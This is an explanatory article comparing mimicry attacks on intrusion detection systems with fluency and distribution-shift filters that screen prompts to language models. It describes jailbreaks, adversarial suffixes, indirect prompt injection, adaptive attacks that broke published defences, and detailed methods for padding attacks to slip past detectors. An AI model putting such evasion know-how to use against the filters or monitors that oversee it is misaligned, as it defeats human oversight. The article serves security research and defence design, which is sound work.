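# Mimicry attacks on anomaly-based intrusion detection and what they predict for fluency filters on language models

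## Background on anomaly detection, signatures and fluency filters

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors a computer or its network traffic and raises alarms about attacks. Some of these systems learn what normal activity looks like and flag whatever departs from it. Researchers built many such detectors from the late 1990s onwards, and within a few years others had shown that an attacker could rework an attack until the detector classified it as normal, which they called a mimicry attack. Since 2023, researchers have placed detectors of the same general design in front of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A fluency filter, for example, blocks prompts that are too improbable as text. These newer detectors have a record of only a few years, so it would be useful to know how much of the older detectors' record, which spans more than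 two decades, applies to them.

### What an intrusion detection system watches

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared an intrusion detection system (IDS) to a burglar alarm, which should alert an administrator to act if someone gets past the perimeter. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes an IDS from an intrusion prevention system, which has the same abilities but can also try to stop the attack, for instance by cutting the connection. The guide is old, but NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without issuing a replacement.

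A host-based IDS monitors a single computer's logs, its running processes, and the files that programs open and change. Many host-based detectors use system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file or start another program. Newer ones often assemble such records into a provenance graph, which *SoK*, a survey of host-based detection (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), describes as a network of processes, files and other entities joined by their recorded interactions. A network-based IDS monitors traffic, usually at a boundary such as where an organisation's network meets the internet. Each kind detects some events that the other cannot, and Scarfone and Mell advise most organisations to run both.

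### Signatures and anomalies

Signature detection compares each event with a list of patterns that describe known attacks. One of Scarfone and Mell's examples is an e-mail attachment named "freepics.exe". A signature that matches this name stops working if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". Signatures therefore work well against known attacks but badly against new attacks and disguised versions of old ones, and an attacker can often disguise an attack just by encoding or encrypting its content. Wagner and Soto left signature evasion out of their study because they thought it was so easy ("child's play").

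Signature detection has nonetheless lasted. Feng and Sakurai (2025), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, report that Snort, a signature tool from 1998, now runs inside Cisco's commercial firewalls, and that Snort and a newer tool, Suricata, are often the core detection engines of large modern systems. They attribute this to transparency, stability and operational maturity. Detectors based on neural networks still face serious deployment difficulties after more than twenty years of research. So a detector may still be worth running even if attackers can evade it.

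An anomaly detector compares current activity with a profile of normal activity, so it needs no description of any attack. In an example from the NIST guide, the profile shows that web traffic takes up 13% of the bandwidth at the network's edge during working hours, and the system alerts an administrator when the share rises well above that. An anomaly detector will also flag new malware that sends out large numbers of e-mails, even though nobody has written a signature for it.

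Anomaly detection can miss harm that looks ordinary. Some harmful acts look ordinary from the start, and an attacker can disguise others. Many systems also keep updating their profiles of normal behavior, so an attacker who begins with a little malicious activity and increases it gradually may train the detector to treat it as normal. False alarms are at least as troublesome in practice. If a company runs a large file transfer once a month for maintenance, and the detector was trained only on the weeks between transfers, the next transfer will probably set off an alarm.

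Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, argued that problems of this second sort explain why so few organisations had adopted anomaly detectors. The detectors need training, ideally in the place where they will run, and they raise false alarms when legitimate use changes. Inoue and Somayaji pointed out that firewalls and virus scanners can also be evaded, but organisations deploy them everywhere because they stop significant threats without burdening anyone much. They thought researchers had given mimicry more attention than it deserved. This is a minority view in the literature on mimicry, but it is a useful check on that literature because a filter on a language model also has to be tolerable to its users.

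### The parts of an anomaly detector

Every anomaly detector has four parts: the features it observes, a model of what is normal, a score for how far new data differ from that model, and a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. In the simple scheme that Stephanie Forrest and colleagues introduced in 1996, the features are the system calls a program makes. The model of normal, in the version that Wagner and Soto describe, is a database of every run of six consecutive calls the program made during a period without attacks. The score for new activity is the number of runs that are not in the database. A mail program would rarely open a file, start listening for network connections and launch a new process in quick succession, so an attack that does this produces several unfamiliar runs and a high score.

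Each part limits what the detector can detect. A detector that records only the names of system calls cannot distinguish a program that opens a shared library from one that opens the password file. The model of normal behaviour has to generalise beyond its training data, so it will also accept some behaviour that no legitimate program produces. The score can also be hard to interpret. Scarfone and Mell warned that analysts often struggle to work out why an alert went off, and Heinzl and Nissl find that today's learned host-based detectors still produce a statistical score with no derivation.

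An operator who lowers the threshold catches more attacks but also raises the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. Scarfone and Mell call this adjustment tuning, and they note that many organisations accept extra false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. When attacks are rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. The tradeoff also depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm from an IDS takes up an analyst's time, whereas a filter that blocks prompts outright turns away a person with a legitimate request.

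Inoue and Somayaji drew anomaly detection as two overlapping sets, one of safe activity and one of activity the detector accepts. Safe activity outside the accepted set causes false alarms, and harmful activity inside it goes unnoticed. The two sets never match exactly because a practical detector measures only a few features of what a program does. Mimicry attacks fall in the part of the accepted set that is not safe. A designer can shrink that part by measuring more features, but a detector that learns from examples then needs more training before it stops flagging new harmless activity.

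### Language models and the filters in front of them

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and it writes by choosing among the likely ones. Developers first train the model to predict the next token on huge amounts of internet text. As NIST (2025) describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, they then train it further on example answers written by people and on human judgements of which answers are better, partly to curb harmful output. After this, the model usually refuses dangerous requests with a message such as "I'm sorry, but I can't do that".

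A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, define it in three steps:

1. The attacker starts with a harmful request *P* that the model would refuse.
2. The attacker applies some transformation *T* and submits the result, *T*(*P*), to the model.
3. The jailbreak succeeds if the model's response fulfils the intent of the original request *P*.

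The third step is important here because the judge compares the response with *P*, not *T*(*P*), so an attacker gains nothing by changing the request into a harmless one. The transformation can take almost any form, such as a role-playing story that a person makes up, a paraphrase by another language model, or a conversation that approaches the subject over several turns. It can also add an adversarial suffix, a string of text found by an automated search, to the end of the request. Safety training has not prevented these attacks, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) still describes safety-trained models as vulnerable.

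The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas the attacker in an indirect prompt injection is someone else, who plants instructions in a web page, e-mail or document that the model later reads while working for the user. NIST attributes the problem to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compares it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. The harms also differ from those of a jailbreak, since a successful injection may leak the user's private data, delete files or send e-mails in the user's name.

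Adversarial suffixes often look like gibberish, so an obvious defence is to filter prompts by fluency. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a fluency filter that computes a prompt's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, and flags the prompt if the value is too high. A distribution-shift filter looks for departures from a benign baseline in other statistics of the input, or in the model's internal states as it processes the input. Neither filter needs a description of any attack, and in that respect both are anomaly detectors.

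A guard model, by contrast, is a separate classifier, usually trained on labelled harmful and harmless examples, that judges whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. It is closer to signature detection because it depends on previously collected attacks, though it can recognise variants that an exact pattern would miss. *SelfGrader* (2026) compares a new detector with both the perplexity filter and guard models such as Prompt Guard and Llama Guard.

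| | Anomaly-based IDS | Fluency or distribution-shift filter |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | A program's system calls, or the volume and content of network traffic | The tokens of a prompt, or the internal states they cause in the model |
| What counts as normal | Activity on record from a period without attacks | Text that a language model finds probable, or a baseline of harmless inputs |
| What triggers an alarm | Too many unfamiliar sequences, or statistics too far from the profile | Perplexity, or distance from the baseline, above a threshold |

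The middle row omits a difference in breadth. A mail program's profile is narrow because the program does only a few things. A fluency filter accepts nearly anything that reads like ordinary writing, on any subject, which leaves an attacker far more room if they can find a way to use it.

### The question, and what would count as an answer

An attacker defeats either kind of detector by finding an input that the detector accepts and that still does the harm. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy, since a harmless prompt passes the filter and an undisguised attack may do its damage while triggering an alarm. Wagner and Soto expressed both requirements as a precise condition on sequences of system calls.

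Wagner and Soto also assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works. If many sites run the same IDS, its code will leak, and an attacker can approximate its profile of normal behaviour by studying other machines that run the same software. An attack designed with such knowledge is called adaptive. Jain and colleagues considered this too demanding a standard for language models, whose owners can keep the model and its filters secret, and proposed limiting the attacker's computing budget as well. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued instead for assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, since the aim is to learn whether the defence works at all. For a comparison with intrusion detection, the stricter assumption seems right because Wagner and Soto made it too.

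Measured attack success rates depend heavily on whether the attacks adapt to the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most. One of these defences, Spotlighting, marks off text with special delimiters so that the model can separate the user's task from planted instructions. The attack success rate was as low as 1% for a fixed set of known injections, but it rose above 95% when the attack could search for wording that worked against the defence. Stopping every attack in an existing collection is therefore very weak evidence that a filter will stop attackers who adapt to it.

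It would be good evidence that the history of mimicry attacks applies to fluency filters if an attacker could alter a prompt that the filter flags so that it passes and still gets the model to do the harmful thing. The test has to check both results on the same altered prompt. It also has to set the filter's threshold at a false-positive rate that real users would tolerate, because a filter that blocks half of all harmless prompts is hard to evade but impractical. If attackers regularly succeed against different filters with the resources available to them, then the history of mimicry attacks is a good guide.

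It would be evidence against transfer if attackers who knew the filter and had ample compute kept failing, or passed the filter only with prompts that no longer worked as attacks. Jain and colleagues thought in 2023 that they might be seeing the second outcome. Searching for a suffix already took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than comparable attacks on image classifiers, and the search worked poorly when the suffix also had to be fluent. They left open whether better search methods would change this. Such failures are weaker evidence than successes because, as Nasr and colleagues put it, an experiment can fail to break a defence but cannot prove it robust.

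A harmful prompt written in fluent English from the start passes a fluency filter without any alteration. This reveals a gap in the filter's coverage, but it doesn't show whether attackers can disguise the attacks that the filter does catch. Both matter to anyone deciding whether to deploy the filter, though only disguise counts as mimicry in the intrusion-detection literature.

The transfer from intrusion detection to language models will probably be imperfect. An attacker who pads an attack with extra system calls knows what each call does, and can work out in advance that the padded attack will still work. Nobody can explain in comparable detail why a particular string of tokens makes a model stop refusing, so the attacker has to test each altered prompt on a model.

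## System-call monitoring and the mimicry attack of 2002

### Stide and pH

A trace of a program's system calls records most of its effects on the rest of the computer. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) defined a program's normal behaviour by the calls that tend to occur close together in its traces. They borrowed the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. The definition stayed stable while standard Unix programs ran normally, and it helped detect several common intrusions involving the mail program sendmail and the printing program lpr.

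Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, gathered normal traces by exercising as many of a program's functions as they could and by recording real use. Their group's software, stide, moves a window of six calls along these traces and stores each distinct run in a database. A new run scores 0 if it is in the database, however often it occurred in training, and 1 if it is not. A single unfamiliar run may be a rare legitimate event, so stide adds up the mismatches over a recent stretch of the trace, such as the last 20 runs.

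The database contains a tiny fraction of the possible runs. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, trained their own version of the method on about 6.3 million calls by `named`, a server that translates internet names into addresses. They found 958 distinct runs of six calls, whereas a system with 200 different calls allows 64 trillion.

Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, added an automatic response. They thought that no anomaly detector could avoid false alarms altogether, so the response had to do little damage when it was mistaken. Their system, pH (short for "process homeostasis"), runs inside the Linux kernel and slows a suspicious program down. If *m* of the program's last 128 calls were anomalous, then

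delay before the next call = 2^*m* × a constant that the administrator sets.

With pH's delay constant set to a hundredth of a second, ten recent anomalies delay each call by about ten seconds, and twenty delay it by nearly three hours. Users barely notice very short delays, but long ones make network connections time out, which effectively ends the program. While the count of recent anomalies is high, pH delays every call, including normal ones. Some filters on language models also keep a running total, across the tokens of a prompt. pH can also refuse to let a suspicious process launch another program. With both responses available, it stopped two attacks on a remote-login service and one that used sendmail to exploit a flaw in the kernel.

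pH stores less information than stide does. Like the 1996 method, it records which calls have come one place before a given call, which have come two places before it, and so on, but not which of them came together. It therefore accepts a run if every one of these pairs is familiar, even when the run as a whole is new. For named, Inoue and Somayaji found that this raised the number of acceptable runs of six from 958 to about 9.4 million. It also cut false alarms from about nine a day to one every four days. They judged pairs the better model, but acknowledged that the additional runs give a mimicry attack more room.

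### The condition for a stealthy attack

Wagner and Soto asked what an attacker who has taken over a program can do without triggering an alarm. Some harm needs no system calls. For instance, a compromised mail program could change "is" to "isn't" in some of the chief executive's e-mails, and a system-call monitor would detect nothing. But most serious attacks need files, network connections or other programs, so the attacker has to issue calls that the detector will check.

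Let Σ be the set of system calls and Σ∗ the set of all finite sequences of them, or traces. Wagner and Soto defined two subsets of Σ∗:

- *A* contains every trace that the detector accepts without an alarm.
- *M* contains every trace that achieves the attacker's goal.

A mimicry attack needs a trace that belongs to both sets, so one exists exactly when

*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅.

This is nearly a definition, but it is useful because a computer can test it, even though both sets may contain infinitely many traces. Wagner and Soto described each set with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one state to another as it reads each system call.

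The automaton for *A* stores the program's last five calls as its state. Adding the next call makes a run of six. If that run is in the database, the automaton drops the oldest call and keeps the new one. If not, it enters an alarm state that it can never leave. *A* is the set of traces that never reach this state. The automaton starts with the five calls the program made just before the attacker took control. These can differ between vulnerabilities, so an attack that works through one may fail through another.

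For *M*, the state records how much of the attack is complete. If the attacker had to issue the harmful calls consecutively, *M* would contain a single trace, which the detector would probably flag. *M* is far larger because the attacker can insert no-ops between the harmful calls. A no-op is a call that has no effect on the attacker's goal, such as requesting the process's identification number and ignoring the answer. A call that normally changes something can also become a no-op if the attacker makes it fail by giving it an invalid argument, such as the name of a nonexistent file. Every detector Wagner and Soto knew of ignored whether calls succeeded. They found that nearly every system call could serve as a no-op. The clearest exception was exit, which ends the process whatever its argument.

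If *N* is the set of no-ops and the attack consists of the calls *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, then

*M* = *N*∗ *c*₁ *N*∗ *c*₂ *N*∗ … *N*∗ *c*ₙ *N*∗,

where *N*∗ stands for any number of no-ops, including none. In the automaton, a no-op leaves the state as it was and the next harmful call advances it by one. The attacker can enlarge *M* further by replacing a call with an equivalent one, for example by using a different method to read a file, and a finite automaton can usually describe these variants too.

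Wagner and Soto ran the two automata side by side to find the overlap. Each state of the combined machine, called the product, is a pair with one state from each automaton, and every system call moves both. The search begins at the starting pair and follows every possible call to unvisited pairs. If it reaches a pair in which the attack is complete and the detector has raised no alarm, the calls along that path are a stealthy attack. If it runs out of new pairs, *M* contains no stealthy attack. The detector's automaton typically had a few thousand states and the attack's had about half a dozen, so the product had tens of thousands and the search took less than a second. The attacker can do this in advance on another computer.

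Some detectors tolerate a few mismatches before they raise an alarm. The same method works on them if the automaton's state also counts the mismatches so far. For a detector that raises an alarm at the seventh mismatch, this makes the automaton about seven times as large. The tolerance gives the attacker more freedom, because the detector accepts some traces with mismatches as well as all traces without them.

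### An example with four system calls

Suppose a program repeats the calls open, read, write, close in a cycle, and its detector uses a window of three. Training produces four runs:

- open, read, write
- read, write, close
- write, close, open
- close, open, read

An attacker takes control just after a close and wants to open a file and write to it. The direct attempt fails at the write, because the run "close, open, write" is not in the database. The attacker therefore inserts a read of zero bytes, which does nothing to the file.

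| Call | Run of three that it completes | In the database? | Progress of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | write, close, open | Yes | File open |
| read (no-op) | close, open, read | Yes | File open |
| write | open, read, write | Yes | Complete |

The product here has only twelve states besides the alarm state, one for each combination of the four possible pairs of recent calls and the three stages of the attack. A longer window would not help the defender, because the attacker's calls now match the program's own cycle exactly. The attack differs only in which file it opens and what it writes there, and this detector records neither. Later monitors that check arguments or the call stack are meant to address this weakness.

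Padding cannot hide every attack. If the attacker needed to delete a file, the delete call would cause a mismatch anywhere in the sequence, because that call never appears in the training data.

### The attack on an FTP server

Wagner and Soto tried the method on wuftpd, a file-transfer (FTP) server, with pH as the detector. pH was the only working system of this kind whose source code they could download. They trained it on hundreds of large file downloads over two days. They chose an existing attack script more or less at random, and pH detected it in its original form.

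The script's payload made 15 system calls, which gave the attacker a command shell with administrator rights. Wagner and Soto merged nine repeated calls into one, leaving seven. They searched for a padded version of these seven calls and found none. No path in the normal database reached three of the calls, including the one that launches the shell, so any attack that used them would cause mismatches.

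Wagner and Soto then changed the goal. They reasoned that an attacker might do just as well by adding an account with administrator rights to the password file, which does not require a shell. This version needed eight calls. After a few hours of work with their search program, they had a stealthy trace of about 135 calls, all no-ops except those eight. It caused no mismatches, so the defender could not have caught it by lowering the alarm threshold.

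Wagner and Soto conceded that their example would have been more convincing without the change to the attacker's goal. But an attacker who wants control of a machine has little reason to insist on a particular way of getting it, so allowing the change seems fair. The failed first search proved that no stealthy version existed among the variants that the researchers had included in *M*. That is more than an unsuccessful attack usually proves, but it doesn't rule out variants outside *M*.

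The training data were also narrow, because the server did little but send large files. This probably made the attacker's task harder, because more varied use would have added runs to the database, which can only enlarge *A*.

The experiment had serious limits. Wagner and Soto never turned the trace into a working attack or ran it against a live machine. Instead, they ran it through stide with the same training data. Stide accepted it, and since stide is stricter than pH, pH should accept it too. They tested one attack script against one program on one Linux configuration. They did not measure how accurately an attacker could predict the database on a target machine, or how many vulnerabilities leave room for code that issues such a long sequence. They thought the evidence showed that a risk existed, but not how large it was.

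They also suggested that detectors record which calls fail. This would make no-ops with invalid arguments much easier to spot, though an attacker could still use harmless calls that succeed.

### Blind spots and the length of the window

Stide's window of six was originally an empirical choice. In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion repeated the original experiments and found that one recorded attack on sendmail caused no mismatch with any window shorter than six. They explained this with the minimal foreign sequence, a sequence that never occurs in training although every shorter piece of it does. A window shorter than the sequence contains only familiar pieces. In the example with four calls, "open, write" is a minimal foreign sequence, so a window of two would be enough to catch the direct attempt. The attack on sendmail needed a window of six because its shortest such sequence was six calls long.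 The need for six was therefore specific to that attack and its training data, and Tan and Maxion quote another group for whom a window of two worked just as well.

In *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002) modified attacks on two Unix programs, passwd and traceroute, until the shortest foreign sequence was longer than stide's window, so that every run of six calls was familiar. This moved the attacks into the set Wagner and Soto call *A*, although Tan and colleagues changed the attacks by hand rather than searching a product of automata. They presented their work about a month before Wagner and Soto did, and they implemented a full attack, which partly fills the largest gap in the FTP experiment. Since two groups working independently beat the same kind of detector on different programs, the weakness was probably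 not peculiar to wuftpd.

A longer window narrows the attacker's choices because more calls have to fit together. Inoue and Somayaji measured what this costs in false alarms. On named, a detector that stored whole runs, as stide does, and one that stored pairs, as pH does, produced the following numbers per day:

| Window length | Whole runs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.07 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 34.24 | 0.94 |
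| 20 | 307.33 | 3.85 |
| 32 | 1,534.08 | 7.11 |

When a detector matches whole runs of system calls, even a window of ten would burden an administrator who has to read every alert. Matching pairs of calls makes longer windows practical, but the detector then also accepts many runs that never occurred in training, so window length alone is a poor guide to how hard a detector is to evade.

Inoue and Somayaji also tried checking only a random selection of the positions in a long window. With eight positions out of 20, whole runs produced about four false alarms a day instead of 307. An attacker who does not know which positions are checked has to make all 20 look familiar, but this protection lasts only while the selection stays secret. They did not test the method against a mimicry attack. Relying on secrecy also departs from Wagner and Soto's assumption that the attacker knows how the detector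 works, although a random selection that differs between machines would be harder to learn than a published algorithm.

### Whether the break-in itself raises an alarm

Wagner and Soto assumed that an attacker could take over a program without leaving any sign in the system-call trace. Many attacks of the time exploited a buffer overflow, in which an overlong input overwrites part of the program's memory and changes which instructions run next. The overwriting involves no system call, so they thought that many vulnerabilities would allow such a takeover.

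The main objection is that the attacker may have to prepare the overflow first. To attack an FTP server, for example, the attacker may log in anonymously and send malformed commands. These commands may cause the server to make sequences of calls that never occurred in training. Because the server is still running its own code, the attacker cannot yet insert no-ops to disguise these sequences. To avoid the anomalies, the attacker may have to exploit the vulnerability another way or use a different one. A jailbreak has no comparable phase, because the attacker writes the whole prompt that the filter scores.

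Tests of complete attacks on four Linux programs support the objection, though unevenly. In an attack on a later version of wuftpd, the break-in (the period before the attacker had control) accounted for 86% of the system calls and 73% of stide's mismatches. In an attack on traceroute, it accounted for only 24% of the calls and 8% of the mismatches. Even if attackers had perfectly disguised everything after the break-in without lengthening the attacks, the overall mismatch rate would have been between 3% and 25% across the four programs.

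These results count against the claim that a whole attack can cause no mismatches. They do not undermine the *A* ∩ *M* condition, since the search can include the break-in by starting with a nonzero mismatch count. Whether a stealthy attack still exists then depends on how many mismatches the detector tolerates. If the detector judges a trace by its overall mismatch rate, an attacker can also lower that rate by adding many normal-looking calls after the break-in.

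Padding is much less useful against pH because pH delays the no-ops too. Suppose the break-in ends with 20 anomalous calls in a row. The attacker then has to make 108 more calls before the first of the 20 drops out of the 128-call window. With a constant of a hundredth of a second, each call takes nearly three hours, so the wait is about 13 days. In the tests on the four programs, even the disguised attacks were delayed by days. An attacker who finds a way to break in with fewer anomalous calls avoids most of this delay, and Wagner and Soto's method then applies much as they described it.

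## Stricter host monitors: call stacks, arguments and provenance graphs

### Checking where a call comes from

Stide and pH recorded which system calls a program made, but not which part of the program made them. In 2001, Sekar and colleagues proposed that a monitor also record the program counter, the address of the instruction making the call. Feng and colleagues extended this in 2003 to the whole call stack. When one function calls another, the computer saves on the stack the address at which the first function should resume. These return addresses show which functions are in progress, so a monitor that reads them can distinguish two identical system calls that the program reached by different routes.

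Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues (2005), in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, explain how call-stack checks limit an attacker. Injected code can no longer make a system call directly, because the call would come from an address outside the program. Even a system call that has no effect raises an alarm unless it comes from the expected instruction. The attacker can get around this once by putting the arguments and false return addresses on the stack, then jumping to the program's own call instruction. But the computer uses the same return addresses to decide where to go next, and the monitor accepts only addresses inside the program, so control returns to the program after a single call. Most attacks need several calls, for example one to gain administrator rights and another to start a shell.

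Some attackers don't need to make any calls of their own. They can change the variable that holds the name of the next file to open and let the program continue. The program then opens the file the attacker chose from the usual instruction, with a genuine call stack, so the monitor has nothing to flag.

### Regaining control after each call

An attacker who needs several system calls has to make the program return control to the attack code after each one. Gao, Reiter and Song did this by hand in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection* (2004). They attacked a very short program that copied its input into a buffer without checking the length. Their code forged a plausible stack for the system call, then sent the program back to the copying step. The program copied the malicious input again, which overwrote its return address again and so returned control to the attack code. The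 attack succeeded against their own versions of both monitors and against a call-stack monitor that Feng's group had built.

Kruegel and colleagues automated the search for ways an attacker can regain control after a system call. Many programs find shared library functions through a table of addresses in writable memory. If the attacker changes an entry, the program jumps to the attack code the next time it calls that function. Programs make almost all their system calls through library functions, so the attacker rarely has to wait long. Programs that contain their own copy of the library don't use such a table, so the attacker has to get one of the program's own instructions to overwrite a return address. This has to happen between two system calls, because the monitor checks the stack at each one.

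Their tool finds these opportunities by symbolic execution, which means working through the program's instructions with unknowns in place of the values an attacker could set. Each instruction or branch may add a constraint on the unknowns. When the tool reaches an instruction that could redirect the program, it solves the constraints to find what the attacker should write into memory beforehand.

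They first tried the tool on three small vulnerable programs that ran a command with administrator rights. In all three, the attack replaced the command without an alarm from either monitor. One of these attacks relied on a coincidence in how the compiler had arranged the data, which a person would probably have missed. They then picked 100 addresses in each of three real servers and checked whether an attacker could regain control from there:

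| Server | Control regained | Function ended first | No way back found |
|---|---|---|---|
| apache2 | 83 | 12 | 5 |
| ftpd | 93 | 7 | 0 |
| imapd | 88 | 11 | 1 |

Most of the failures occurred because the tool started in the middle of a function and had no information about where that function would return. A real attacker can often find this out. For the slowest server, all 100 searches took about 12 seconds in total.

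These figures are not attack success rates, because Kruegel and colleagues did not attack the three servers. An attacker would still need a vulnerability and a sequence of calls that the monitor accepts. But the tool removes most of the difficulty that the call-stack check was supposed to add, which leaves the attacker with the mimicry problem that Wagner and Soto had already solved for simpler monitors.

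Others soon automated more of that problem. *Automated discovery of mimicry attacks* (2006) combined a model of a program's calls with a model of the operating system's security-critical state. The attacker specifies an unsafe state, and the search finds accepted sequences of calls that lead to it. The search found attacks on wu-ftpd and passwd that researchers had previously found only by hand. *Static Analysis on x86 Executables for Preventing Automatic Mimicry Attacks* (2007), by Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi, defeated the 2005 attack by using a map of the program's possible control flow.

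### How much harder evasion becomes

Gao and colleagues also measured how much each additional observation costs the attacker. They compared monitors that record

- *S*, the system call's number;
- *P*, the number and the program counter;
- *R*, the number, the program counter and every return address on the stack.

They also varied how many previous calls the monitor remembers. If two monitors learn from the same runs and remember the same number of calls, the one that records more never accepts a trace that the other rejects. Writing *A* for the set of accepted traces, as before,

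*A*(*R*) ⊆ *A*(*P*) ⊆ *A*(*S*).

Recording more can therefore only reduce the overlap between accepted and harmful traces. It doesn't guarantee that the overlap disappears.

The test attack added an administrator account to the password file, which took six system calls on most of the servers Gao and colleagues studied and three on standard Apache. They searched exhaustively for the shortest sequence that included these calls and caused no alarm. On a version of Apache patched to confine it to part of the file system, a type *R* monitor with a memory of one call accepted an attack of 28 calls. With a memory of two or more calls, no attack was possible. A type *P* monitor with the same memory still accepted an attack.

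The difference comes from paths that the program can never take. Suppose a program reaches the same write instruction from two functions and then behaves differently depending on which one it came from. A monitor of type *P* treats the two visits as one state, so it accepts a trace that arrives from one function and continues as if it had come from the other. An attacker can use such a trace unless the monitor also checks return addresses, which distinguish the two visits.

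"Impossible" here applies to one set of attack calls against one learned profile. Wagner and Soto's first search also found no attack, but they succeeded after changing the attack's goal. Gao and colleagues assumed that the training data covered all normal behaviour, so they did not measure how many false alarms the stricter monitors would cause.

A longer sequence may not matter much to an attacker who can make as many calls as they like. The amount of data can matter more, because the attack code has to carry forged addresses for its calls. For the server proftpd, these addresses took up a few kilobytes in some configurations, which may not fit in the buffer the attacker is exploiting. Reading the return addresses slowed a large compilation job by less than 6%, and Gao and colleagues recommended that monitors always do it. They also suggested moving functions to random positions in memory,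 so that an attacker would not know which addresses to forge. This makes the attack harder, but code already running inside the process can search memory for the functions.

### Checking the arguments

Call stacks don't reveal which file a program opens. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, therefore built a monitor that ignores the order of calls and learns what their arguments normally look like. One of its models uses the length of a string. If the strings in training had mean length μ and variance σ², a longer string of length *l* gets the score

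*p*(*l*) = σ² / (*l* − μ)²,

which is an upper bound on the probability of a string deviating that far from the mean. Suppose file names have a mean length of 20 and a variance of 25. A name with 30 characters scores 0.25, while one with 220 scores about 0.0006. Padding doesn't help here, since a longer string only gets a lower score. A second model compares how unevenly the string uses its characters. These models often disagree, so the monitor combines their scores with a Bayesian network instead of adding them up.

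Argument checks work against some mimicry attacks because no-ops tend to have strange arguments. According to Inoue and Somayaji, an earlier monitor by Kruegel and colleagues detected Wagner and Soto's attack for this reason. But Mutz and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor will miss an attack whose arguments are indistinguishable from normal ones. The name "/etc/passwd" is short and consists of ordinary characters, so the two models above would probably not flag it. Kruegel's group suggested adding a sequence detector, which would make the attacker satisfy both kinds of check.

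### Provenance graphs and how attackers evade them

Many recent host monitors use provenance graphs to track activity across the whole machine instead of one program. In these graphs, system calls are edges that link nodes such as processes and files. If a browser downloads and runs a file, and the new process contacts an unknown server, the graph connects these events even if they are hours apart.

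Goyal, Han and colleagues, in *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do* (2023), tested whether mimicry still works on such detectors. The detectors they studied divide the graph into small pieces, summarise the pieces as a list of numbers, and raise an alarm if that list is too far from the lists for harmless graphs. The pieces have to be small for the method to be practical. Unicorn looks only three steps from each node, and ProvDetector cuts paths off at ten. An attacker can therefore start a short chain of new processes and do harmless things at the end of it, too far from the break-in for the detector to connect the two.

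The attack itself stays the same, and the attacker only adds activity copied from the victim's normal behaviour. What to add depends on the detector:

- StreamSpot counts all pieces equally, so enough harmless activity of any kind outweighs the attack.
- Unicorn compares how often each kind of piece occurs, so the attacker adds harmless pieces in their usual proportions.
- ProvDetector examines only the 20 rarest paths and tolerates a couple of misfits. The attacker finds a harmless path that is even rarer than the attack and repeats it about 18 times, which pushes most of the attack out of the sample.

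Goyal and colleagues also tested Pagoda and a detector based on a neural network. They evaded all five every time. For three of them, they reported roughly how many edges the attacker had to add:

| Detector | StreamSpot dataset | DARPA dataset |
|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 300,000 | 80,000 |
| Unicorn | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| ProvDetector | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The first dataset contains 100 recordings of one browser attack. The second comes from an exercise in which professionals attacked a small network for the US defence research agency DARPA, and the test used one of their intrusions. So the 100% success rate covers many runs but only two attacks. Goyal and colleagues also had to rebuild some of the detectors because they could not obtain or run the original code.

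Even the evasion that needed the most edges only made the attack roughly as busy as normal use, since a harmless graph in the first dataset has about 295,000 edges and the original attack had only 28,000. StreamSpot's edge count is also high because the evasion method was crude. Adding pieces in their usual proportions evaded StreamSpot with about 40,000 edges.

Goyal and colleagues evaded StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector simultaneously by first adding the rare paths and then restoring the usual proportions. Doing this in the opposite order failed. They also carried out an attack on a live machine, including a version in which the attacker could not read the victim's logs and visited popular websites as cover. None of the three detectors raised an alarm, although some of the cover visits appeared among ProvDetector's most suspicious paths.

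### Detectors that judge each node

Goyal and colleagues suggested that detectors might do better if they judged individual nodes instead of whole graphs, because harmless activity elsewhere would then not dilute the attack. Several newer detectors do this. Flash, for example, predicts a node's type, such as process or file, from its surroundings and flags the node if the prediction is wrong.

Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban, in *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies* (2026), built a tool called Contorter to evade these detectors. For each malicious node, it looks for a harmless node of the same type that the detector already rates as similar, and copies that node's connections. If the detector still flags the malicious node, Contorter tries similar nodes that the detector classifies as harmless with higher confidence. The table gives average recall, the share of malicious nodes flagged, before and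 after evasion by an attacker who knows the detector. E3 and OpTC are DARPA datasets.

| Detector | E3, before | E3, after | OpTC, before | OpTC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
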